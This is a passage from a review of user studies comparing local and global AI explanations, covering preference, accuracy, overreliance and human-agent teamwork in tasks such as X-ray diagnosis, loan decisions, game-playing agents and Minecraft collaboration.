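These figures measure how much the text helped, and a chart may gain more from text because it was harder to read without it. The ratings themselves come closer to comparing the two levels. Averaged over both conditions, the local charts scored about 3.87 for understanding and the global ones about 3.67. But the local charts alone ranged from 3.63, for a heatmap of a circuit board, to 4.26, for the biography, a spread three times the gap between the levels. The lowest score, 3.32, was for a global chart, a SHAP beeswarm plot, which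 shows the attributions for a whole dataset as a mass of coloured dots. Any overall difference could therefore be due to a few charts that were unusually easy or hard to read.

The biography heatmap scored highest on the statement about how the model works, even though it showed only one prediction. One clear example may be enough to make people feel that they understand the whole model. The text also mixed explanations of overall behaviour with explanations of individual predictions. For example, the text beside the heatmap of a single circuit board included the general rule that boards with a quality score below 90 are rejected.

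Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied trust calibration by asking people to judge two models that recognise handwritten digits. For each model, 100 participants saw an overview of the whole dataset, with a dot for every image and colours showing where the model was certain or uncertain. They also saw a few of the images, with their labels, beside the overview. Participants could judge a model by how much uncertainty the overview showed, or by whether the images labelled uncertain looked hard to read.

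When the researchers asked what had most influenced people's judgement, 36 of the 85 respondents named the overall amount of uncertainty and 29 named the single images. A gap this small would not be surprising if people were evenly divided between the two. The question was also about what people had used rather than what they preferred, and someone might rely on the overview because it is quick to take in but still like the examples better. Some found the overview's background shading confusing.

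Another 96 participants saw only accuracy percentages for the models. Their satisfaction with these did not differ significantly from the first group's satisfaction with the pictures, which covered both levels (p = .248). Newen and colleagues still recommend combining the levels, arguing that one can help if the other is confusing.

Studies may disagree partly because some predictions are easier for people to check than others. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the studies that favour global explanations involve tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where it is hard to see how the data lead to the prediction and users want to know each variable's effect. When the evidence is a text, users can read it and reach their own conclusion, and many studies find that they do not ask for a global explanation.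 The digits are easy to check in the same way.

### Recommendations that only the user can judge

A recommender system has no objectively correct output, because whether a suggestion is good depends on the user. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) studied one that suggests computer science papers. The system's local explanation listed two to four terms that accounted for one suggestion. Its global explanation was a sidebar of the 80 terms that mattered most to the user's whole feed. Users could adjust their recommendations by raising or lowering a term's weight in either explanation.

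Thirty researchers each spent up to 15 minutes making a feed as relevant to their interests as they could. Half used the local and the global explanation in separate sessions, and the other half had both at once. People with both were more confident that they could explain how the system should change than people with only the global explanation (p = .015) or only the local one (p = .030). However, neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Confidence did not differ between the local and global explanations.

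The written comments were more one-sided. Nine of the 30 participants said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, and only one mentioned not using the global explanation. The interface may be partly responsible, because users had to press a button under a paper to see its local explanation. When both levels were available, the local terms also appeared at the top of the global sidebar, and Radensky and colleagues suspect that this drew attention away from the local explanations.

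Participants used the global and local explanations for different purposes. Four used the global explanation to avoid unintended bias in their feed. One of them noticed that the system was favouring a particular author and lowered that author's weight to see more work by unfamiliar people. Two others learned about their own interests, such as what their chosen papers had in common. Two people found the local explanations useful when a suggestion was unexpected but interesting. One wanted to know why such a paper had appeared so they could get more like it. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' point that surprise makes people curious.

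Having a global explanation also changed what people wanted from the local ones. The system added some randomness to the local terms to give users a wider choice of terms to adjust. People who also had the sidebar wanted less variety (p = .038, again before correction). They could make adjustments in the sidebar, so they needed the local terms only to explain the suggestion.

A second study, also with 30 researchers, used ready-made feeds on set topics. Neither level of explanation helped significantly more with spotting irrelevant papers or recognising relevant ones that the system would rank too low. The apparent advantage of having both explanations did not reappear. Radensky and colleagues think people may have found it harder to say how a feed should improve when they had not chosen its topic. If so, studies of recommenders need to use people's real interests, even though this makes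 participants harder to compare.

### People who differ from the majority

An average rating can obscure opposite preferences. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) had 49 people rate local and global explanations for models that predict coronary heart disease. A local explanation gave the conditions that put one patient at high risk, such as an unhealthy weight combined with heavy drinking. A global explanation listed all the model's rules for high risk and identified the one that applied to the patient. Because the global explanation included a local one, people who preferred it may have wanted both.

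On average, participants rated local and global explanations about equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, local explanations scored 0.66 for completeness and 0.69 for understandability, while global ones scored 0.69 and 0.73. Neither difference was significant. Participants did, however, find the global explanations much wordier.

The researchers then used an algorithm to sort participants into three groups by their answers. In one group, 11 people strongly preferred local explanations. In another, 16 people strongly preferred global ones but criticised how they were written. The remaining 22 rated global explanations highest, but with little difference between the levels. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that most people preferred global explanations. In total, 38 of the 49 did, but 22 of them had only a weak preference.

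The groups also need testing, because this kind of algorithm will divide any set of answers into groups, and the ratings used to define a group cannot also confirm that it exists. A better test would be whether the same people make the same choices with other patients. Still, the two groups with strong preferences tended to use the extremes of the scale, which suggests that the near-tie in the averages was not just due to indifference. The available demographic data did not explain who preferred what. Most participants were under 30, so they were unlikely to need such a prediction themselves, and real patients might answer differently.

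Expertise is one possible explanation. Radensky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. The chess example would suggest the reverse, but the chess players were choosing what help to accept, while the novices and experts were trying to understand a model.

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried adapting explanations to each person, but they varied the form of the explanation, not its level. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a heatmap of the scene or a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and people could spot these because the explanation cited something irrelevant,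 such as the time of day.

People liked sentences best and trees least, though 20% of them (three or four people) preferred trees to heatmaps. Several performed worst with the form they liked best. Trees could have ranked last because people disliked global explanations, since the tree was the only form that laid out the car's general logic. Their low rank could equally be due to reading time, because Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues found in a larger study of 30 people that trees also took longer to read (*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*).

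Silva and colleagues then built a system that chooses a form for each person at each junction. It records whether the person asks to see a form again and how often they take a wrong turn with it. From these records it calculates two sets of probabilities for choosing each form, d<sub>P</sub> based on preference and d<sub>T</sub> based on performance, and combines them:

d<sub>B</sub> = λd<sub>P</sub> + (1 − λ)d<sub>T</sub>

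The weight λ is roughly the system's estimate of the chance that the person will take the right turn. When a mistake seems unlikely, the system mostly follows the person's preference. When one seems likely, it mostly uses whatever form has helped that person most. In this invented example, the driver likes heatmaps but does best with sentences:

| Form | Preference (d<sub>P</sub>) | Performance (d<sub>T</sub>) | Mistake unlikely (λ = 0.9) | Mistake likely (λ = 0.2) |
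|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Heatmap | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Sixty people each tried this balanced system and one alternative. They felt the balanced system accommodated their preferences better than one that chose forms at random (p = .04), and they accepted wrong advice less often with it (p = .03). A system that followed only preferences received more positive feedback during the drive than the balanced one (p = .02), but people using it accepted wrong advice more often (p = .02) and took longer routes (p = .04).

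The feedback people gave while driving did not match their later judgements. Afterwards, they tended to say that the balanced system had accommodated their preferences better than the one that followed preferences alone. They also rated a system that considered only performance well, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the balanced system. Silva and colleagues suggest that people did not mind explanations in a form they disliked as long as they were making progress.

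The balanced system did no better than giving everyone sentences, which had already worked best for most people. Its advantage is that designers would not need a separate study to find the best form first. However, the system needed the correct turn to count mistakes and set λ, and an assistant with that information could always give correct advice. A practical version would need another source of correct answers, such as satellite navigation for driving.

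## Whether the preferred level improves decisions

An explanation that people like can still lead them to worse decisions. In the driving experiment by Silva and colleagues, people who always received their preferred form of explanation accepted wrong advice more often. In experiments that compare local and global explanations, local ones tend to work better when the AI is right, although several of the explanations labelled global barely fit that description. When the AI is wrong, neither level reliably stops people from following it.

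### Diagnosing chest X-rays

One direct comparison appeared in *Radiology* in November 2024. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 were still in training. For each physician, the AI gave the correct diagnosis in six randomly chosen cases and a wrong one in the other two.

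One group saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that had led to the diagnosis. The other saw what the researchers called a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition shown beside the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Expert radiologists made both kinds to imitate a good AI system.

| Physicians' correct diagnoses | Local explanation | Global explanation |
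|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| AI wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

The difference was significant when the advice was correct (p < .001) but not when it was wrong (p = .39), although two wrong cases per person may have been too few to detect a real difference. If the measured differences are accurate, local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong, so they would produce more correct diagnoses overall unless the AI was wrong at least three-quarters of the time. That calculation treats every mistaken diagnosis as equally harmful.

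The "global" explanation was a poor example of one, because it changed with each diagnosis and, apart from one reference image, showed nothing about how the AI handles other X-rays. The experiment mainly compares two ways of justifying a single diagnosis, and only the box showed the physician where to look. A physician who has overlooked a fracture may see it at once inside a box, but a picture of another patient's fracture doesn't help them find it. The largest gaps were for a rib fracture (64% correct with the box, 46% with the typical image) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% and 80%). Without those two cases, the overall gap shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7.

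Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box, and they agreed with it more quickly. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher with local explanations whether the AI was right or wrong, so physicians may have saved time partly by checking less.

The experiment did not show that radiologists prefer local explanations, despite AuntMinnie's headline. No physician saw both kinds, and the two groups' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly (p = .37). The type of explanation changed what physicians did but did not clearly change their opinion of the advice.

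Expertise also mattered. When the advice was correct, the box helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-experts find confident advice with a box especially persuasive, while experts are especially sceptical of low-confidence advice with only a typical image. However, the boxes were also tighter and the typical images more typical when confidence was high, so the quality of the explanations could be responsible.

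The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind increased or reduced overreliance. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without marks on the X-ray and found that the marks helped physicians who were not radiologists. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could not measure overreliance either.

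*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with incorrect AI advice. For example, a box that fits around a real shadow on the lung might make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more believable, whereas a box around empty space would show the physician that something had gone wrong.

The two levels may also expose different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed explanations from an AI that classifies how far a cancer has spread. An explanation tied to individual lesions helped them notice mistakes about those lesions, but not mistakes in how the AI combined the lesions into a stage. A more abstract explanation lowered their confidence when they detected faults in the AI's overall decision-making, but they found this explanation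 hard to interpret. These findings come from interviews, which do not show how often either explanation would prevent a wrong decision.

### Approving loans and choosing job applicants

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their own experiments, in which people accepted or rejected loan or job applications with AI advice. They report 242 participants, 146 in the loan task and 96 in the hiring task. They compared local explanations, which listed how much each input contributed to the AI's recommendation, with "model-centric" explanations, such as rules.

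When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 46% (odds ratio 1.46, p = .030). The regression table implies that accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when the AI reported low confidence, and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. The AI's confidence had a larger effect than the explanation, with high confidence nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision.

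When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, local explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) and increased it among people with a high need for cognition (p = .041 for the difference between these effects). Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details discourage less analytical people from copying the AI blindly, while more analytical people use the same details to convince themselves that its answer is right.

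This is an interesting idea, but the evidence for it is weak. To begin with, the overreliance rates in the paper's text do not match its regression table. In a logistic regression, the relevant coefficients add up to a number x, and the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

For people low in need for cognition who saw a model-centric explanation, x is 1.44, which gives a probability of 81%. A local explanation lowers x by 0.94 to 0.50, which gives 62%. The paper's text reports 28% and 11% instead.

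| Need for cognition | Explanation | x | Overreliance from the table | Overreliance in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 1.44 | 81% | 28% |
| Low | Local | 0.50 | 62% | 11% |
| High | Model-centric | 0.70 | 67% | 17% |
| High | Local | 1.40 | 80% | 24% |

Each effect has the same direction in both columns, but people usually copy a wrong answer in the first column and usually resist it in the second. One possible reason is that the table's baseline is the hiring task. The full model may have included a term for the loan task, where people perhaps copied the AI less, and the table may have left that term out.

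The result also rests on only 133 decisions, or about 33 for each combination of trait and explanation if they were evenly spread. The reduction in overreliance among people low in need for cognition was not significant by itself (p = .10). The paper is also unclear about how the analysis divided people by this trait. It mentions a median split in one place, a standardised score in another, and a comparison of the "tails" in a third.

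The original experiments found neither pattern. The loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), had 288 participants in six groups. Lists of contributions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .035, against a threshold of .01 that allowed for several tests), and need for cognition made no significant difference (p = .78). In the hiring experiment, *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people saw the AI's help only if they asked for it. Neither the type of explanation nor need for cognition significantly affected accuracy or overreliance. The reanalysis covered narrower sets of decisions, where a chance result can more easily look like a pattern.

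The number of participants is also uncertain. With 288 people spread evenly over six groups, the two groups in the reanalysis should contain about 96 people, not 146. The reanalysis includes 472 decisions on applications where the AI was right, which also suggests about 96 people. Each person in the loan task judged five such applications, so 96 people would have made 480 of these decisions and 146 would have made 730.

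A more basic problem is that both groups in the loan task saw explanations of individual recommendations. The "model-centric" explanation was an Anchor rule, which also covered similar applications, but the software generated a new rule for each application. The task therefore did not compare local explanations with global ones. In the hiring task, the reanalysis describes the model-centric explanation as global, but the abstract of the original experiment lists a "local/global" explanation and no purely global one about the model, so that group may have seen both levels. The odds ratio of 1.46 is therefore modest evidence that people do better with a list of contributions than with a rule when the AI is right, and little evidence about whether local or global explanations work better.

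### Working out what a game-playing agent wants

A loan officer judges one recommendation at a time, but someone who relies on an agent that acts step by step also needs to know its overall goal. Two related experiments tested which explanations help people work out that goal.

Huber and colleagues showed 133 people clips of three agents playing Pac-Man. The clips came either from random moments or from moments when the agent's choice mattered most, as selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half the participants also saw saliency maps over the clips. No group saw only local explanations, because a local explanation must be about a particular situation, and choosing which situations to show already gives people information about the agent's overall behaviour.

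Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also judged which agent played better in each of three pairs.

| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better player chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

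Seeing important moments helped people pick the right objects, both without saliency maps (p = .008) and with them (p < .001). It also helped people choose the better player, though this gain was significant only without the maps (p = .014). Saliency maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. Scores for picking objects were half as high when the maps were added to random moments, but the researchers tested only for an improvement.

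The maps were easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent whose attention was spread across the screen because it seemed to be considering more information, but it had not yet learned which information was important. The maps may still have helped people describe the agents' strategies, which the scores did not capture. Among people who saw important moments, those who also saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 points against 1.5, p = .088), mainly because they noticed that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man.

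Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the same design but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition. For each moment, a bar chart showed how much reward the agent expected from each source, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. In one experiment, 127 people studied agents driving on a motorway, and in another, 159 studied agents playing Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two goals each agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent between them.

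This time the local explanation helped in both experiments. People who saw the reward-decomposition bar charts gave more correct answers than people who saw only clips (p < .02 for driving and p < .001 for Pac-Man). Among people who saw only clips, showing important moments instead of random ones helped in Pac-Man (p = .002) but not in driving. It made no significant difference in either experiment for people who also saw the charts, so combining the two levels was no better overall than showing the charts with random moments.

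Combining charts with important moments may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The share of correct answers about this agent was 18% with random clips, 26% with important clips, 44% with charts for random moments and 55% with charts for important moments. But the confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap heavily (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%), so the difference between them could be due to chance.

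The charts probably did better than the maps because they came much closer to answering the question, which was whether the agent valued speed. A chart shows how much the agent expects to gain from speed, while a map shows only where the agent was looking. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. The charts also came with still images, while the maps lay over moving video, where people found them hard to follow.

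People were best at judging what an agent values in general, a global question, when they had local explanations. They saw charts for five moments in Pac-Man or eight in driving, and could look for what these had in common. A few local explanations can therefore give people global knowledge, provided the examples cover the behaviour they need to know about.

### Why people like explanations that help them less

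People who perform better with an explanation are sometimes, but not always, more satisfied. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, people who saw important moments without maps did better at picking objects and were more satisfied than people who saw random moments (3.63 against 3.17 on a five-point scale, p = .021). In Septon and colleagues' driving experiment, people answered better with the bar charts but were no more satisfied or confident. In their Pac-Man experiment, people rated important clips without charts about the same as the charts, even though they learned more from the charts.

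The gap was wider in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), in which 231 people tried to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next. Each person received the car's policy as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program of if-else statements. All four described the complete policy, so the explanations were all global and differed only in format.

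Participants watched four clips and predicted the car's next moves, then repeated the task with the explanation. People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text (p < .001), and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary paragraph (p < .01). Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < .05).

The researchers also calculated a score that took people's confidence into account:

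score = Σ c<sub>a</sub>δ<sub>a</sub> − Σ c<sub>b</sub>δ<sub>b</sub>

Here δ is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and a and b mean after and before the explanation. Someone who was very confident (0.8) of a wrong prediction and then equally confident of the right one would gain 1.6 points. The tree scored about 2.5 points higher than the simplified text. Even the program, which people rated the hardest form to use, scored 1.4 points higher than the text.

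A likely reason is that simplified text is pleasant to read but harder to use for prediction. To predict the car's next move from text, a person has to find the conditions that apply and work out how they fit together. A tree already shows these connections, so the person can follow one branch at a time. Silva and colleagues found that sentences worked best for most of their drivers, perhaps because those drivers only had to judge one suggested turn and each sentence gave the reason for it.

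Each participant saw only one form of explanation, so nobody chose between the text and the tree. People's attitudes also depended on whether an introductory video ended with the car crashing or reaching a finish line, although the same policy drove the car in both. Their ratings of the explanation may therefore partly reflect their feelings about the car.

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, one group saw counterfactual explanations, which gave examples of changes to an application that would have reversed the AI's recommendation. People found these harder to understand than lists of contributions (p = .015), but a follow-up analysis suggested that they improved accuracy (p = .0015). Both types are local explanations, so even within one level, the explanation people find clearest may not help them most.

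A familiar format can also make bad advice more persuasive. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news article on a 2026 experiment, reports that radiologists diagnosed most accurately when a large language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors use in their own work.

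People may also like a fluent explanation that is false. Zhang and colleagues found that people preferred explanations based on an agent's decision tree to the alternatives, and also predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with them. Participants found these explanations as helpful for prediction as ones written by a human expert. But, as described earlier, they could not reliably identify false statements, and some still liked an explanation after noticing that it did not fit the agent's strategy.

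These findings are compatible because it is easier to judge whether an explanation makes sense than whether it is true. For example, a rescue robot might explain that it left room 12 because nobody was there. An operator needs only common sense to find this convincing, but would have to check the camera to learn that soot on the lens had hidden the floor.

### Whether people can check the evidence

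The 2025 survey of explanation studies by data analysis task suggests that global explanations help more when people cannot check the AI's conclusion by reading the source data. The X-ray experiment fits this account, since a trained physician can examine the image and the box showed where to look. So does the puzzle used by Szőcs and colleagues, in which hidden weights determined the score and broad advice worked better, although that was advice and not an explanation. Loan applications are harder to classify because anyone can read an applicant's income and credit history, but these do not show whether the applicant will repay. The survey's account would therefore predict an advantage for global explanations, which Cau and Spano could not test because their rules explained individual applications.

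The survey's pattern comes from comparing studies that also differed in their participants, explanations and measures. A direct test would give people the same two explanations in two versions of a task, one with the source data visible and one with it hidden. People who can check the evidence may not do so, however. The physicians could see the X-ray and reopen it in a full viewer at any time, but when the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong too.

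## Acting alongside an AI on a shared task

A physician can stop to study an explanation because the X-ray will not change. But when a person and an AI are working on a task at the same time, stopping to read interrupts the person's own part of the work. Suppose the operator of the rescue robot is now in the building too, searching the west wing while the robot searches the east. The search of the west wing stops while the operator reads why the robot left room 12.

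Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, give two reasons why explanations should help people who work with an AI agent. People who know what the agent is doing and why can adjust their own actions to suit. They will also trust the agent more, and so make better use of what it tells them.

To test this, they had 16 people and a software agent search a set of rooms for coloured blocks and deliver six of them in a fixed order. The players could not see each other, so a person might waste time on a room the agent had just checked. The agent always reported what it saw and did. In one version of the game it also stated its goal, for example "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block".

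Teams took about as long when the agent gave its goals (596 seconds) as when it didn't (593 seconds, p = .95). But people felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it gave its goals (6.1 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale, p = .030). Fifteen of the 16 said they got the right amount of information with the goals, while ten said they got too little without them.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that people may have lost as much time processing the longer messages as they gained from better coordination. They also note that people could usually guess the goal from the action and that finding the blocks involved luck. Times varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a minute.

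### Building a house in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments comparing a very short local explanation with a diagram of the AI's policy. A person and an AI-controlled character build a house of 89 pieces in the computer game Minecraft. The AI gathers wood and stone, makes some of the tools and parts, and leaves its surplus in a shared chest. Only the person can place the pieces. The person cannot send the AI messages, so they have to anticipate what it will fetch to coordinate with it.

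The researchers wrote the AI's policy by hand as two small decision trees. The first infers what the person is doing, and the second selects the AI's next job based on that inference. Each tree has two layers of tests and four possible results. The second tree has a different version for each of the five phases of building the house.

The experiments compared three displays:

- **No explanation.** The person sees only the game and a view of the AI's own screen, which they have in all three conditions.
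- **Status explanation.** A short phrase gives the result the tree has just reached, such as that the AI is chopping birch wood.
- **Decision tree.** The person sees the tree itself, with the active path highlighted.

These displays only partly match the distinction between local and global explanations. The status phrase shows what the AI is doing but little about why. The tree is a global explanation only of the current phase of building, and its highlighted path is also a local explanation of the current action.

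### Pausing the game to test awareness

The first experiment tested how well each display supports situation awareness. It used Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, whose name is unrelated to global explanations. The researcher freezes a simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks factual questions, then checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. This measures what people know rather than how well informed they feel.

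Interruptions also distract people and can make them perform worse. To keep this from affecting the building times, Paleja and colleagues had a separate group of 48 people watch games instead of playing. Each person watched about ten minutes of play with each display, in random order. The game stopped every two minutes for three multiple-choice questions on each level of awareness.

| Level of awareness | Example of a question | Status phrase against no explanation | Tree against no explanation |
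|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2. Understanding | Does the AI consider the wood in the chest when it decides? | Better (p < .05) | Better (p < .001) |
| 3. Predicting | What will the AI do next if the person repeats their current action? | No significant difference reported | Better (p < .05) |

The tree also scored higher than the phrase on understanding (p < .05), but the researchers report no significant difference between the two on prediction. The tree was the only display that clearly improved on having no explanation.

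Many of the questions suited the tree. The level 2 questions covered which actions the AI's current strategy allowed and what information it used, both of which a viewer could read directly from the diagram. One level 3 question was about what conditions would make the AI mine cobblestone, which someone who remembered the tree could answer without much of a mental model. The phrase contained far less of this information but still improved understanding, perhaps because people learn what the AI can do by watching a series of actions. Similarly, people in the experiments by Septon and colleagues worked out an agent's general priorities from a handful of local explanations.

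### Novices and experts

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft played the game themselves. Each built the house once alone and then three times with the AI, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different AIs, although all three had the same policy. The researchers measured performance by how long the team took to finish.

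The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided people into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts". Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the tree (both p < .05). They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < .05), but that test combined the phrase and the tree, so it does not show that each of them slowed experts down.

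Half of the participants also saw the AI's guess about what they were doing. Experts who saw this guess took longer than experts who saw only how the AI chose its own actions (p < .05). The guess made no significant difference to novices.

People's opinions of the AI did not match these results. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, which the researchers combined. People rated the AI with the tree higher than the AI that gave no explanation on its qualities as a teammate, how good a partner it was to work with, how close they felt to it and how intelligent it was. The phrase raised only the closeness rating. The tree had an advantage on trust, and on whether the team had improved, only among the 15 people who did not see the AI's guesses about them. Ratings of likeability, of how fluently the team worked and of how much the AI contributed did not differ significantly.

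So people thought better of a teammate that came with a tree, although the tree had not made either group faster. The researchers report no significant difference between the tree and the phrase on any scale, and they did not ask people to choose between them, so we can't conclude that people preferred the tree.

### How much the Minecraft result can support

The researchers divided participants into novices and experts only after finding the two clusters, and with groups of just 13 and 17 people, a few unusual games could have changed the results. The slowdown among experts was only just significant (t(33) = 2.09, p ≈ .04). But the solo build came before any explanation, so the explanations cannot have influenced who counted as a novice. The "novices" were slower builders who already knew the game, so the results may not apply to real beginners.

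The phrase and the tree differ in length and format as well as in level. Novices might have done just as well with a short global explanation, such as "I fetch whatever you are not collecting" (an invented rule), or badly with a long local one. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the size of the explanations. Their results support giving slower players brief explanations, but do not show that local explanations are better for these players than global ones.

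The second experiment also did not measure the players' awareness. The researchers assumed that the tree would help players predict the AI because it had helped the people who watched. But those people had nothing else to do, while a player busy laying planks may never have looked at the tree long enough to learn it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether players understood the tree but did not need it, or did not have time to read it.

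Experts may also have had little to learn about the AI. The researchers had adjusted it in a pilot study to make it highly cooperative, and they suggest that it already behaved roughly as an expert would expect. An agent with odd habits would be a better test, since even an expert would need to be told about them. Participants in the block-delivery game also said they assumed the agent would cooperate until they saw otherwise.

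### What the attention costs

Paleja and colleagues conclude that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from the information. Experts who saw more information took longer, which fits this conclusion. People's ratings of their mental workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, but looking away from the game could slow a player down without feeling like hard work, so the ratings do not rule out that the explanations distracted experts. Tracking players' eyes would test this more directly.

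Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 180 people play a faster game, in which they defended cities by shooting down incoming missiles. Some missiles were harmless, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. Each person used one of six visual displays and played both with and without an agent that did the aiming. The agent made correct decisions 80% of the time, and the player could take over at any time.

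The researchers designed two displays for each level of situation awareness. The table shows how performance changed, in percentage points, when people aimed for themselves with a display instead of without one.

| Display | Intended level | Change in share of dangerous missiles hit | Change in share of hits that were on dangerous missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1 | −1 | −1 |
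| Numbers showing which missiles to hit first | 1 | +4 | +5 |
| Squares whose size shows a threat's priority | 2 | +7 | +1 |
| Lines showing where missiles are heading | 2 | +3 | +5 |
| The agent's planned path from target to target | 3 | −9 | −1 |
| A graph of the team's performance | 3 | 0 | +2 |

People who saw the agent's plan hit a significantly smaller share of the dangerous missiles than people who saw any other display except the threat shapes. A plan should in theory help with prediction, but the missiles move while a player traces its path across the screen. Players may also have tried to follow the agent's order of targets instead of judging the threats themselves.

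Daronnat and colleagues conclude that displays for levels 1 and 2 help most, but of the two level 1 displays, only the numbers improved performance, not the shapes. How quickly a player can use a display may therefore matter more than the level of awareness it was meant to support. All six displays concerned the missiles or the score at that moment, so the experiment did not test a global explanation of the agent's policy.

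When the agent did the aiming, people who saw its plan took control for less time than people in three of the other groups. They also trusted the agent more than did people who saw the threat shapes. The plan display, which hurt performance most when people aimed for themselves, thus made them more willing to leave the aiming to the agent. Workload ratings again did not differ significantly between displays. Neither did situation awareness, but here people rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, which is a weaker test than pausing the game to ask them what is on the screen.

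### Explaining only when it affects the other player

If attention is scarce, an AI could explain itself less often. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a cramped kitchen and cook soup. Unlike the Minecraft helper, the AI could do everything the person could, and its policy had been trained by reinforcement learning. One part of the AI chose among twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried them out. The AI could give the chosen subtask as its status explanation.

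The AI chose a subtask afresh at every step of a game that ran at ten frames a second. When the researchers displayed every choice to eight students in a pilot study, the students found the stream overwhelming and concentrated on playing. In the main experiment, the AI therefore gave an explanation only in four situations:

- The person was in its way, or nearly so.
- It was starting a step that the soup depended on, such as adding the last onion.
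- It had travelled a certain distance since its last message.
- It had switched to a new subtask.

The 38 participants each played four 80-second games. Fourteen received the AI's messages as text at the bottom of the screen, ten heard them in a synthetic voice, and fourteen received none. The AI waited at least six seconds between messages.

The messages did not significantly improve performance. People without them scored 125 points on average, compared with 114 for the two explanation groups combined (p = .136). Scores rose faster with explanations, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6 without them, but this difference was not significant either (p = .087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the AI.

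The faster improvement could also be a recovery from a poor start. If the scores are averages over all four games, these slopes imply that the explanation groups began about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. They may have found the messages distracting at first, or they may have included weaker players.

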